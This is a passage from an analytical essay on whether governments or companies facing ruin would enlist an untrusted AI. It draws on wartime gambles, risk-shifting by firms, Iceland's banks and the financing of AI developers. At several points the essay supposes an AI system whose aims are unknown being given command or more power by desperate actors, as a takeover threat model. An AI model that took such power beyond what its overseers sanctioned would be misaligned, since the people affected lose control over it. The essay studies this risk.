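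These cases are evidence about both the ruin rate and the enlistment rate, but they are weaker evidence about the enlistment rate because people often remember a shock for the gambles leaders took during it.

### How crises in different systems join

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) models a crisis as needing both a *stress* and a *trigger*. A stress is a slow process, such as growing debt, that weakens a system over years or decades. A trigger is a fast event, such as a large bankruptcy, that pushes the weakened system out of its normal state. Before 2008, for example, banks had come to depend on one another through opaque securities based on overvalued housing. The collapse of Lehman Brothers then set off a cascade of defaults.

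Crises in different systems may share a stress, as when an ageing population strains both hospitals and public finances, or they may share a trigger. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system starts or worsens a crisis in another. In a feedback loop, each crisis keeps making the other worse. A shared stress or trigger is roughly what earlier sections called a common shock, while domino effects and feedback loops are forms of contagion.

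These links affect the chance of several enlistments in the same year. Suppose ten of the 20 actors in the earlier example are governments and ten are companies, and each group has one shock year in ten. If the groups' shock years are unrelated, the chance of at least one enlistment is 8.9% a year and the chance of two or more is 1.0%. If the same shocks hit both groups, the chances are 8.3% and 1.4%, as in the original example. Researchers who studied only companies could not tell which case applied.

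Lawrence and colleagues define a *polycrisis* as a set of causally linked crises in several global systems that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. Critics doubt that the word explains anything. The historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis an illusion and said it was just "history happening". Drezner, in *So you're worried about a polycrisis*, objects that the warnings depend on powerful feedbacks that may not exist. Cant (2025), in *The mirage of polycrisis*, argues that the concept takes the place of a structural explanation.

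Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, thinks people easily imagine or exaggerate connections between bad events. He also points to buffers, such as higher prices that reduce demand and central banks that respond to inflation. One crisis can also relieve another. In 2022, China's slowdown held down the price of oil, which softened the effect of the war in Ukraine on Europe's economy.

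Lawrence and colleagues agree that a word for any coincidence of crises would be of little use, so their definition requires causal links. They also admit that nobody knows exactly how today's crises are connected. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood argue in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion*, a separate reply to Ferguson, that the situation is new, partly because people have changed the climate so much. That novelty is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation from history, but neither it nor a definition can show that wars, pandemics and financial crises cause one another. Each link in a historical chain therefore needs its own evidence.

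### 1914 to 1923: the fall of the empires

The First World War began after a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia a month later. The stresses behind the war, including rival alliances and nationalism within the empires, were older than this trigger. By the end of 1916, Germany was fighting on two fronts, and the British blockade had left its cities short of food.

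Germany offered peace talks that December, and the Allies refused. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the German fleet, wrote in a memoir reproduced by War Times Journal that this refusal led to unrestricted submarine warfare. On 22 December, Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, promised in a memorandum (translated in German History in Documents and Images) that such a campaign could force England to sue for peace in five months. According to Cheshire Roll's *Germany’s submarine campaign 1917*, he planned to sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month.

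The Spectator (1917) carried a report that Karl Helfferich, a senior German minister, had warned in February 1916 that unrestricted submarine warfare would probably bring America into the war and could prove more fatal to Germany than to England. The Kaiser nevertheless approved the campaign on 9 January 1917. The John Quincy Adams Society's *WW1 Unrestricted Submarine Warfare Reader* (2026) explains that many of those involved thought American entry hardly mattered, because Britain would be out of the war within months. The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

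The German navy met its target, sinking more than 600,000 tons a month on average from February to June. Britain fought on by controlling its shipping more tightly, growing more food and eventually organising convoys. Holtzendorff's staff had predicted the sinkings well but misjudged how people would respond to them. Leaders who can test an untrusted AI's weapon designs, but not its aims, could make a similar mistake.

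Germany's position was also less desperate than it looked. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated on 15 March, nine weeks after the Kaiser's decision, and Russia's army soon began to disintegrate. If the Kaiser had waited until the spring, he might have seen less need to risk war with America.

#### Lenin's return

Germany next gambled on Vladimir Lenin, a revolutionary in exile in Zurich who wanted Russia to leave the war. He also wanted workers to overthrow capitalist governments everywhere, including Germany's. German officials let him and about thirty companions cross Germany by train, and he reached Petrograd on 16 April 1917. Germany also sent money to his party, the Bolsheviks, though historians disagree about how much this helped them.

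The Bolsheviks took power on 7 November 1917 and made peace in March 1918, giving up huge territories. Germany thus got what it wanted from Lenin and moved dozens of divisions to the western front, but it still lost the war. Soviet diplomats in Berlin gave German revolutionaries money and pamphlets until the government expelled them in early November 1918. The Kaiser fell days later, though military defeat did far more than Soviet help to bring him down.

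Germany's help for Lenin is only a loose analogy for enlisting an untrusted AI. The Germans knew Lenin's aims and gave him no authority inside Germany, whereas an untrusted AI's aims are unknown. But the Germans didn't need to trust Lenin, because he also wanted Russia out of the war. A ruined government might likewise accept an AI's help without believing its assurances, if their interests seemed to coincide for a year or two.

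Russia's Provisional Government, which had replaced the Tsar, took a risk closer to enlistment. In September 1917 its leader, Alexander Kerensky, feared a coup by his army commander, Lavr Kornilov, and asked the socialist councils for help. The Bolsheviks were gaining support in these councils. Workers' militias received weapons to defend the capital, and many of them sided with the Bolsheviks, who overthrew Kerensky two months later.

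Hungary's Social Democrats made a similar choice in March 1919. The Allies were demanding more Hungarian territory, and the Social Democrats hoped Soviet Russia would help Hungary resist. They merged with the Communist Party, whose leaders were in prison. The communist Béla Kun soon dominated the new government, which lasted 133 days.

#### The governments that did not gamble

At least eleven governments faced ruin in these years, and only Germany, Kerensky's government and Hungary's Social Democrats clearly gambled in this way. The leaders of Belgium, Serbia and Montenegro went into exile. Romania signed an armistice in December 1917, Bulgaria in September 1918 and the Ottoman Empire a month later. Nicholas II abdicated, and Austria-Hungary's last emperor, Karl, secretly sought peace in 1917. Karl's predecessor had attacked Serbia in 1914 partly because he feared for the empire's survival,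 so a broader definition of such gambles would include that attack as a fourth.

Russia's collapse relieved its enemy Germany, while Bulgaria's surrender left its allies, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, more exposed.

### 1929 to 1941: from the slump to Pearl Harbor

The Great Depression helped bring down several Latin American governments before Europe's big banks failed in 1931. Export prices fell after 1929, and foreign loans dried up. Soldiers or armed rebels overthrew the governments of Bolivia, Peru, Argentina and Brazil between June and October 1930. Chile's president fled in July 1931 after protests, and soldiers deposed El Salvador's president that December. The slump contributed to both the 1930 coups and the 1931 bank failures, which came too late to have caused those coups.

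The European failures began with a rescue in 1929, when Austria's government pressed the country's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, to take over a failing rival. The Creditanstalt revealed its own huge losses on 11 May 1931, and the Austrian cabinet fell in June during a dispute over guaranteeing the bank's debts. In Germany, the textile company Nordwolle had bet that wool prices would rise and had hidden its losses when they fell. Nordwolle's collapse helped bring down one of its lenders, Danatbank, which closed on 13 July.

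The company Nordwolle gambled when it was close to ruin. Its directors gained a little time and passed some of the losses to the banks.

The trouble then spread to Britain. The Labour cabinet broke up in August over spending cuts, and Britain abandoned the gold standard on 21 September. In the United States, about 2,300 banks suspended business during 1931.

In Germany, the slump contributed to a gamble much like enlisting an untrusted AI. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, before the banking crisis, and exceeded 30% in both elections of 1932. By then, conservatives around President Hindenburg were ruling by decree without a majority in parliament. On 30 January 1933, Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who had arranged the deal, believed a cabinet with only three Nazis, including Hitler, could control him. Within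 six months, Hitler had banned every other party.

#### Do financial crises usually strengthen extremists?

Germany's experience could be exceptional. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, tested the link between financial crises and extremism using 827 elections in 20 advanced economies from 1870 to 2014. They identified systemic banking crises from existing historical datasets, which avoids choosing crises because extremists did well after them.

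In the data since 1919, far-right parties won an average of about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. A second method, which follows each country from the start of a recession and adjusts for growth and inflation, puts the rise at about 30% of the far right's previous vote share. After recessions without a banking crisis, the rise was only about 8%. The far left made no comparable gains.

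The evidence is less clear for the years between the world wars. Germany and Italy account for part of the increase in those years, and far-right parties also gained a lot in recessions without banking crises. It is also uncertain whether banking crises matter more than other severe recessions. Across the whole period, the far right's estimated gain after five years was 33% for recessions with a banking crisis and 12% for severe recessions without one. That difference was not statistically significant, though it was clearer in the earlier years of the recession.

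Strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations also rose, from about 1.2 a year before a crisis to nearly three afterwards. After 1945, governing parties lost support following financial crises, whereas voters tended to rally behind the government in other kinds of severe slump. Most of these effects faded within ten years. In the version published in 2016, Funke and colleagues again reported shrinking government majorities and rising political uncertainty.

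Financial crises therefore appear to raise the ruin rate, but usually by making ministers lose elections. A party that grows from 6% to 10% of the vote rarely takes power, and most ministers can survive losing an election. The sample also leaves out Latin America, so it can't show how often financial crises lead to coups.

#### Japan's choice of war

The causal link between the Depression and Pearl Harbor is weaker, because it depended on several separate choices by Japanese leaders and officers. The slump cut Japan's silk exports and discredited its civilian politicians. In September 1931, army officers began the conquest of Manchuria without the cabinet's approval, and full-scale war with China followed in 1937. In July 1941, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets, and by August it had in effect stopped selling Japan oil.

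Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had about two years' supply in reserve. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared the country to a patient who would decline without surgery but might be saved by a dangerous operation. On 1 December the government made its final decision to go to war, and on 7 December it attacked Pearl Harbor.

Japan could have sought an end to the embargo by withdrawing its troops, at least from Indochina and probably from China too. Its leaders saw that as a kind of ruin, even though the country would have survived. They had also helped create the emergency. A model that treats ruin as an outside event leaves out cases like this, in which leaders gamble to escape the results of an earlier gamble.

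Of the ten ruined governments in this case, only Germany's and Japan's clearly gambled. The other eight governed Austria, Britain and the six Latin American countries. The British and Austrian cabinets lost power through ordinary politics. Bolivia's president, Hernando Siles, is a borderline case because he tried to extend his time in office just before he lost power.

### 2020 to 2026: pandemic, war and two energy shocks

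The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ruined some of the same governments, though the pandemic probably didn't cause the invasion. Stimulus spending and broken supply chains contributed to inflation from 2021. The invasion on 24 February 2022 and the sanctions that followed pushed energy and food prices higher. Governments that had borrowed heavily or lost income during the pandemic were less able to cope.

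Sri Lanka lost most of its tourists in 2020 and stopped paying its foreign debts in April 2022. Protesters stormed the president's residence that July, and Gotabaya Rajapaksa fled the country. Zambia had already defaulted in November 2020, and Ghana suspended most payments on its foreign debt in December 2022. All three countries turned to the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Ukraine's government faced a more immediate danger because Russian troops were on the edge of Kyiv. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in the capital, and his government relied mainly on its own army and friendly states.

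None of these four governments clearly took a comparable gamble. Sri Lanka's came closest, because it delayed asking the IMF for help and kept paying bondholders while its reserves ran out. It was betting that the economy would recover in time, and ordinary Sri Lankans suffered much of the harm when it didn't.

Russia was not clearly ruined when it gave power to a dangerous agent. In 2022 it let the mercenary company Wagner recruit prisoners and take a leading part in major battles. In June 2023, Wagner's fighters seized a military headquarters in Rostov and marched towards Moscow. An estimate based only on ruined actors would miss governments that enlist untrusted AI when they are merely under pressure.

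The 2026 war in the Middle East caused another energy shock, but its effect on the world economy had been fairly mild by October. The Irish Times (2026) reports that the IMF then expected global growth of 3.1% for the year, unchanged from its April forecast, and inflation of 4.7%. The IMF attributed the mild effect to rerouted shipments, fuel stocks, government support and economies that use less energy than in past decades. Heavy investment in AI also supported demand.

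This is the kind of buffering that Smith described, though average growth is a poor measure of how the weakest countries are doing. The IMF described a split world economy, with some countries doing better than others, and warned that a long war could raise governments' borrowing costs. It is too early to know how many governments the shock has ruined.

The energy shock could also affect the exposure window. The IMF warned that limits on energy supply could weaken the boost from AI investment. If those limits also slowed AI development, a shock that ruined more governments might delay the systems those governments would want to enlist.

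### The leaders history forgets

Across the three periods, five of the 25 ruined governments clearly gambled. Four of the five, all but Japan, gave help or power to a hostile or rival group. These four cases are not a reliable basis for an enlistment rate of 16%, partly because of how historians and writers choose cases.

Remembering only the shocks in which at least one actor gambled makes gambling look more common than it is. Suppose every shock ruins ten actors, and each gambles independently with the same probability. If that probability is 1%, an average of 10.5% of the actors in the remembered shocks will have gambled. If it is 5%, the average is 12.5%. The fivefold difference almost disappears because every remembered shock contains at least one gambler out of ten. At 20%, the average is 22.4%, so the distortion is much smaller when gambling is common.

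The list of 25 ruined actors is also incomplete. A minister who quietly resigned is less famous than one who appointed Hitler, and so more likely to be left out. The list also includes no companies. Adding the American banks that suspended business in 1931 would bring the total to more than 2,300, and nobody knows how many of their directors made reckless loans beforehand. The share of gamblers therefore depends heavily on which actors are counted.

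Choosing famous shocks biases this list further, because the chains of events they started ended in revolution or war. The 2008 crisis ruined many banks, and protests helped bring down Iceland's government in January 2009, but central banks rescued the largest lenders and no great-power war followed. Including shocks like this would add more ruined actors to the list and probably lower the share who gambled.

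Current events can also distort the choice of cases. Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024), in *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, note that only four of the top ten risks in the World Economic Forum's 2023 report remained in the top ten a year later. They suspect that the experts surveyed were reacting to recent headlines. Someone looking for historical parallels to AI may likewise remember Lenin's train more readily than Romania's armistice.

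The count may also miss some gambles, because people often remember successful ones as good judgment and some failed ones stay secret. A fairer estimate would start with a list of ruined actors, chosen without regard to what they did next, and then count how many gambled.

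## Field data and experiments on how actors behave near ruin

Actors near ruin often become more cautious. Those who gamble tend to expect severe personal punishment if they give up, or to have nobody above them who can stop them. Ruined actors may gamble somewhat more when many others are ruined too, but the evidence for this is weak because nobody seems to have compared the same kind of actor when few others are ruined and when many are.

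This evidence bears only indirectly on the enlistment rate, *q*, because it comes from studies of wars, oil wells, bank loans and games played for small sums, none of which involved an untrusted AI.

### Leaders who keep fighting

A leader's expected fate after losing office may matter more than the chance of losing it. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Goemans argues that democracies and dictatorships tend to withdraw from wars they are not winning, while mixed regimes fight on in the hope of reversing the course of the war. In a mixed regime, several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it.

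The reason is the punishment each leader expects. A democratic leader who accepts a modest defeat will probably lose office and retire in safety. A dictator who accepts one can often suppress his opponents and stay in power. The leader of a mixed regime can't suppress his opponents as thoroughly, and they may imprison, exile or kill him even after a modest defeat.

Suppose that a leader loses 20 units if he retires safely and 100 if he is imprisoned, exiled or killed. If he fights on, he has a 25% chance of winning and a 75% chance of a disastrous defeat, after which any leader would be imprisoned, exiled or killed. He therefore loses 75 units on average by fighting on. The democratic leader would lose only 20 by settling, and the dictator would keep his office, so both prefer to settle. The leader of the mixed regime would lose 100 by settling, so he fights on.

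If these leaders cared only about staying in office, as in Goemans and Fey's model, the democratic leader would fight on too, because a settlement would certainly remove him. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model of how disputes start (*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, 2025), democratic leaders are generally reluctant to enter disputes with other states, but they similarly gamble for resurrection when their risk of removal is high. The theories therefore conflict on whether a democratic government near ruin should have a low *q*.

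Blame may matter as much as the type of regime. Prorok (2013) argues that leaders whom supporters and opponents blame for a civil war are more likely to be punished if it goes badly, so they have more reason to prolong a losing war. A leader who inherited the war can end it more easily. If the same holds for other crises, a president whose policies bankrupted the country would be more likely than a successor who took office after the default to enlist an untrusted AI.

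However, a leader who is very willing to fight on could still refuse to enlist an untrusted AI, because fighting on continues an existing policy, while enlisting the AI starts a new and strange one. Data on how long losing wars last are therefore better evidence of which leaders have a motive to enlist an AI than of how many would do it.

### Firms close to default

Better measurements exist for companies. Economists call it *risk-shifting* when an indebted firm gambles at its creditors' expense. Chen and Duchin describe the evidence for it as mixed, and two of the best-known studies reached opposite conclusions.

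A healthy firm normally invests less when the future is unusually uncertain, because it can wait and learn more. Shareholders of a distressed firm may want it to invest more, since greater uncertainty improves their chance of a large win. *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer, 2008) found in 40 years of data that distressed firms did invest more when volatility was higher. Their investments also created less value in uncertain times, as we would expect if some of them were bad bets.

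Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, measured how risky the projects themselves were. He studied 184 American oil and gas firms, which have to report their spending on exploratory and development wells separately. Firms drill exploratory wells to find new oil or gas, and 26.4% of these wells failed. They drill development wells to tap reserves they have already found, and only 4.3% of these failed.

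This industry should be a good place to find gambling. Gilje notes in a 2015 draft that drilling a well takes one to a few months, so one big discovery could rescue a company in time. Firms gained ten times what they had spent on exploration in 13% of the yearly records and didn't recover their costs in 27%.

The firms nevertheless took less risk as they approached distress. On average, they put 32% of their investment into high-risk projects. That share was about a fifth lower in years when a firm's debts were in the top quarter of the sample, and it also fell in the years before a bankruptcy.

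High debt might not have caused this caution, because a firm that plans to drill safe wells can borrow more. Gilje therefore used the price shocks of 1998 and 2008. He compared firms that had similar debts beforehand but different mixes of oil and gas, so the same shock damaged some much more than others. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the badly hit firms and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The badly hit firms cut their risk-taking relative to the others.

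Both studies may be right, since a distressed firm could invest more in uncertain times and still choose safer projects. Eisdorfer inferred gambling from the amount and value of investment across many firms, while Gilje observed the type of project in one industry. Gilje's measure is more direct, but drilling may be unusual because a development well offers a struggling firm fairly reliable income.

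Creditors may also explain part of the disagreement. Gilje found the largest cuts in risk among firms with bank loans, debts due soon and strict *covenants*, which are conditions that give a lender more control if the borrower breaks them. None of these covenants mentioned exploration, but a firm that feared breaking one had a reason to be careful. *In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019) studied industrial firms after hurricanes and found that moderately distressed firms did gamble. They moved towards riskier, less valuable lines of business and, according to the paper, then failed unusually often. Highly distressed firms didn't gamble, because they had broken covenants and their creditors stopped them.

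This suggests that *q* could be low for a company whose bank is watching it and much higher for a government at war. No lender can take control of an army when its front is collapsing. An ally that supplies the army's weapons might have some of that power, but only if it learns of the AI in time.

The average can also be low when *q* is fairly high. Suppose 100 firms each put 32% of their investment into risky projects, and all then come close to default. If 90 cut the share to 24% and ten double it to 64%, the average falls to 28%. A study of averages would find that distressed firms became more cautious on average, although one in ten had gambled heavily. The probability of at least one enlistment depends on how many actors are like those ten, which these averages don't measure.

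### A gamble inside a global crisis

Iceland's three largest banks, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir, took large risks during a crisis that affected banks everywhere. The country's banking system grew from 100% of GDP in 1998 to 900% in 2008 (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017, *The Rise, the Fall, and the Resurrection of Iceland*). After August 2007, the banks could no longer borrow easily on international markets. According to *Gambling for resurrection in Iceland* (Baldursson and Portes, 2013), they should have reduced their lending and saved foreign currency, but instead they expanded and refinanced their owners' investments.

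Glitnir's loans to Baugur, the holding company that was its main owner, and to related firms rose from about 40% of the bank's capital in September 2007 to 85% in March 2008. Kaupthing lent another €1 billion to companies related to Robert Tchenguiz, who sat on the board of Kaupthing's largest shareholder, while other banks were protecting themselves against his losses. Baldursson and Portes also calculate that Kaupthing itself made over 60% of the stock-exchange purchases of its shares in its last four months, which kept the price from collapsing. Iceland's three largest banks failed on successive days in October 2008.

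Baldursson and Portes explain this with a model of a bank whose risky loans have gone bad. If the bank calls in the loans, it recovers only part of the money, the regulator sees the loss, and the owners lose their stake. If it extends the loans, it can hide the problem and hope that markets recover.

For example, suppose a bank's owners have a stake of 8 in it, and the bank has lent 30 to borrowers who can't repay now. Calling in the loans recovers 18, so the loss is 12, which leaves the owners with nothing and costs the bank's creditors 4. Extending the loans gives a 20% chance of full repayment and an 80% chance of recovering nothing. The owners can then expect 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 instead of zero, while the creditors' expected loss rises from 4 to 0.8 × 22 = 17.6.

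Some of the lending may have been looting. In their account of the theory, Baldursson and Portes note that bankers who have given up hope may loot the bank by lending to their own companies, so loans to owners fit looting as well as gambling. A looter isn't trying to avert ruin, so we learn little about *q* from his behaviour. Courts convicted four former Kaupthing bankers of fraud and market abuse over a secretly financed share purchase, but that deal was meant to support the share price, which fits a gamble for resurrection better than looting.

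The three banks were also not fully independent examples of gambling. They lent to one another's owners, financed purchases of one another's shares and depended on the same regulators. Iceland is better counted as one case. Because it is a famous case, it has the same selection problem as the historical cases in the previous section.

It is most useful for showing how a shared crisis can weaken supervision. Baldursson and Portes point out that a regulator with several large banks in trouble may be reluctant to close the first, for fear of bringing down the rest. Foreign creditors had provided most of the banks' funding, so Iceland's authorities also had some reason to join the gamble. Early in 2008, the central bank relaxed its rules on collateral (assets a borrower pledges as security), and by October it had lent the banks 20% of GDP against unsecured bank bonds.

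### People and organisations under threat

Psychologists also disagree about what danger does to decisions. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed the *threat-rigidity thesis* in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), a review of research on individuals, groups and organisations. They argued that people under threat take in less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on familiar responses. This can work well in a familiar situation but badly in one that has changed.

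Threat rigidity could lower *q* where AI is new and raise it where people use it every day. An army that falls back on familiar methods is unlikely to hand its command to a system it has never used. But if the army already relies on AI for planning, giving it more authority may be the familiar response. Concentrated control also means that fewer people have to agree to enlist the AI, and a leader who takes in less information may not hear the experts' warnings.

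The *desperation-threshold model* of Benoît de Courson, Daniel Nettle and colleagues makes a more precise prediction. It assumes that people's first priority is to keep their resources above some critical level, such as the cost of food and rent. Someone who needs 100 and has 110 should avoid risks, because a small loss would be disastrous. Someone with 80 might accept a bet with a 25% chance of winning 30 and a 75% chance of losing 20. The bet loses 7.5 on average, but without it he is certain to fall short.

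De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle tested this in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025), using hypothetical gambles and a survey of 472 adults in France and Britain. As people's resources increased, their willingness to take risks first fell and then rose, forming the V shape the model predicts. The pattern appeared when people rated their own resources but not with an objective measure. This gives some support to defining ruin by what leaders expect, but the effect needs further testing because it depends on which measure researchers use.

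*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Nettle and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from an experiment with real consequences. About 1,000 British and American adults played a game in which they could work together or steal from one another. Players whose resources fell below a critical level stole more, even when stealing lost them money on average. These desperate players responded somewhat to the severity of punishment, although the model predicted they would ignore it.

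The threshold model could explain why the firms in Gilje's study became cautious, if most of them were in danger but still just above their threshold. It fits the hurricane study less well, because there the moderately distressed firms gambled and the worst-off did not. Creditors may have stopped the worst-off firms from gambling, which the model leaves out because it describes only what an actor wants to do.

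No published wargame or survey experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether officials delegate more to AI as defeat approaches. A useful experiment would give officials the same offer from the same untrusted system and randomly vary how close they are to losing and whether their allies are safe or also losing. Without varying the allies' situation, it could estimate *q* but not how *q* changes when crises cluster.

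### Solitary and shared ruin

Kayser and Peress found in *Benchmarking across Borders* (2012) that voters judge their economy against those of other countries, so they punish a government less for a slump when many countries have one. If Prorok is right about blame, a leader who can point to a worldwide crash should have less reason to gamble.

Later work weakens this argument. Arel-Bundock, Blais and Dassonneville, in *Do Voters Benchmark Economic Performance?* (2021), questioned the statistical method behind such findings and found little support for them. Company boards don't seem to fully allow for shared trouble either. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Jenter and Kanaan found that boards were more likely to dismiss chief executives when the whole industry had done badly.

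Even if voters compare, this mostly affects the ruin rate, because a president whom voters forgive doesn't expect to lose power and so isn't a ruined actor. The comparison lowers *q* only if those who still expect to lose power also expect milder treatment afterwards. That seems plausible for a minister who loses an election during a recession, but much less so for a dictator whose army is deserting.

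Shared ruin can raise *q* by removing safer options. Shleifer and Vishny explained this for companies in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992). The best buyer for a bankrupt airline's aircraft is usually another airline, but if the whole industry is in trouble, the other airlines can't afford them. The bankrupt airline then has to sell cheaply to someone who values the aircraft less, or not sell at all. A government that is losing a war can ask its allies for troops or money, but they have little to spare if they are losing wars too. Ukraine could get weapons from friendly states in 2022 partly because those states were not fighting invasions of their own.

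Glitnir had both problems. On 23 September 2008, the Nordic bank Nordea declined to buy assets from Glitnir's Norwegian subsidiary. After Glitnir failed, a group of Norwegian savings banks bought the subsidiary for €35 million, and a month later the bank leading the group valued it at €236 million. That bank's chief executive also chaired the board of the deposit insurance fund that had pressed for the sale, although he didn't take part in the fund's decision to refuse more time. The low price may therefore reflect more than a shortage of buyers.

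A lack of safer options doesn't fully explain why Iceland's banks gambled. They had such options for at least part of the crisis, but their owners had a personal reason not to use them. Baldursson and Portes think the banks might well have survived if their managers had acted promptly in the summer of 2007, though the owners might not have. In April 2008, the governor of the Bank of England advised Iceland to shrink its banking system, perhaps by selling whole banks abroad, but nobody passed this advice to Iceland's prime minister.

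Financial ruin may also reduce trust. In the stealing experiment, groups with more desperate players had lower trust, because people who had been robbed stopped trusting the others. Lower trust might likewise make it harder for ruined governments to pool their forces or agree on a joint rescue. But strangers in an online game are weak evidence about governments, and governments that share an enemy have strong reasons to cooperate.

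The field studies give conflicting hints about the overall effect. The distressed firms Eisdorfer studied invested more when uncertainty was high, which is often when many firms are doing badly at once. The firms Gilje studied became more cautious in two shocks that hit their entire industry. However, he compared harder-hit firms with less affected ones in the same shock, so his experiment can't show whether the harder-hit firms would have been more cautious if they had been in trouble alone.

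We can at least work out how much the loss of exits would have to matter. Suppose a ruined actor enlists untrusted AI with probability 5% if it has a safer way out and 20% if it doesn't. If two-thirds of ruined actors have a safer way out in calm years, *q* is 10%. If only one-third do in shock years, *q* rises to 15%, just above the level of about 14% at which greater willingness offsets the effect of bunching in the 20-actor example. If milder punishment also cut every actor's probability by a tenth in shock years, *q* would be 13.5%, just below that level.

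These inputs are invented, and small changes in them determine whether clustering raises or lowers the risk. The evidence slightly favours a higher *q* in shared ruin, because the loss of buyers, allies and strict supervisors affects actors who are already ruined, while voters' forgiveness mostly prevents ruin. The evidence doesn't support assuming that *q* doubles. The estimate also leaves out government rescues, which can give many actors a safe exit at once.

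## Market evidence: could an AI investment bust ruin several developers at once?

An AI investment bust could ruin several developers at once, because they depend on the same suppliers and raise money from many of the same investors. The fall in AI share prices in October and November 2026 made money harder to raise, especially for OpenAI, but by early December no large developer seemed close to bankruptcy.

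Unlike other companies, developers already own the kind of AI that a ruined actor might enlist, so a desperate developer can give its own system more power without first having to get access to one, as a government would. Market data are mainly evidence about developers' ruin rate. Developers' recent conduct is weaker evidence about their enlistment rate.

### How the money goes round

Training and running AI models take a great deal of computing, and most developers rent it. Data centres take years to build, so a developer commits to buying computing from a cloud provider for years ahead. The provider, or a company that builds for it, borrows against that commitment and spends much of the loan on chips. Chipmakers and cloud providers also invest in developers, because they gain when developers grow, and the developers spend part of that money on computing.

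Analysts call this *circular financing*, because some of a supplier's money returns to it as sales. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Investors provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Because the debt has to be repaid, customers or new investors eventually have to supply all of that revenue except the amount covered by equity, or about $1.1 trillion, plus interest.

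Such deals can be sound if the developer finds enough paying customers, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. Two advocacy groups argue in a report that circular deals make it very hard to know how much genuine revenue AI earns, according to Common Dreams' *Working People Will Pay a High Price*. Some of the borrowing is also hard to see, because hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud services, often support loans with leases or guarantees while a separate company borrows the money to build the data centre. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

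Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts on 26 October 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. It must pay much of that regardless of how much it uses. Many of its customers, however, can cut their spending or leave at short notice, and in June customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

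Press reports give different totals for Anthropic's commitments, partly because the company redacted its own total. Kahn's figure rises to as much as $750 billion when chip leases are included. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), MarketWatch's $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic may never have to make, while Reuters' $518 billion comes from an earlier confidential draft, and Anthropic had to pay about 80% of that amount whatever happened.

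Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI supply Anthropic with computing and also develop rival AI models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's. According to the filing, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing is available.

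### How one developer's default could reach the others

If a developer with commitments like these stopped paying, its suppliers would lose money first. One supplier, SpaceXAI, would lose about $37 billion a year, and it needs money for its own models. A smaller cloud company that had borrowed against the developer's promise to pay might not be able to repay its lenders.

Suppliers that had invested in the developer would lose both their investment and their sales, leaving them less money to support other developers. Lenders would also reconsider every data centre that depended on a similar promise. Vamvakidis and Wu describe how trouble at a company that received investment lowers revenue forecasts and valuations, which weakens the debt in the same deals. Investors might also doubt the surviving developers, even those with no financial link to the failed one.

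Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, appears at several points in this chain. It sells chips to the cloud company CoreWeave and owns nearly 10% of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% on Report of Delayed SEC Filing* reports that Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee part of the value of an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could lose sales and have to honour the guarantee while its CoreWeave shares were losing value.

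But a developer's failure can help its rivals. They might gain its customers, engineers and unused data centres. The data centres would be valuable to a company like Anthropic, which has had more demand than its computing capacity could meet.

Developers also compete for investors' money. ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* ("The air has gone out of the bubble", 2026) quotes an investor who called OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale, because OpenAI was asking many of the same investors for money.

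How a developer's failure affects its rivals therefore depends on the cause. The rivals are probably safer afterwards if the developer failed because customers preferred them, but if it failed because businesses everywhere want less AI than expected, the rivals were already in trouble and the default makes things worse.

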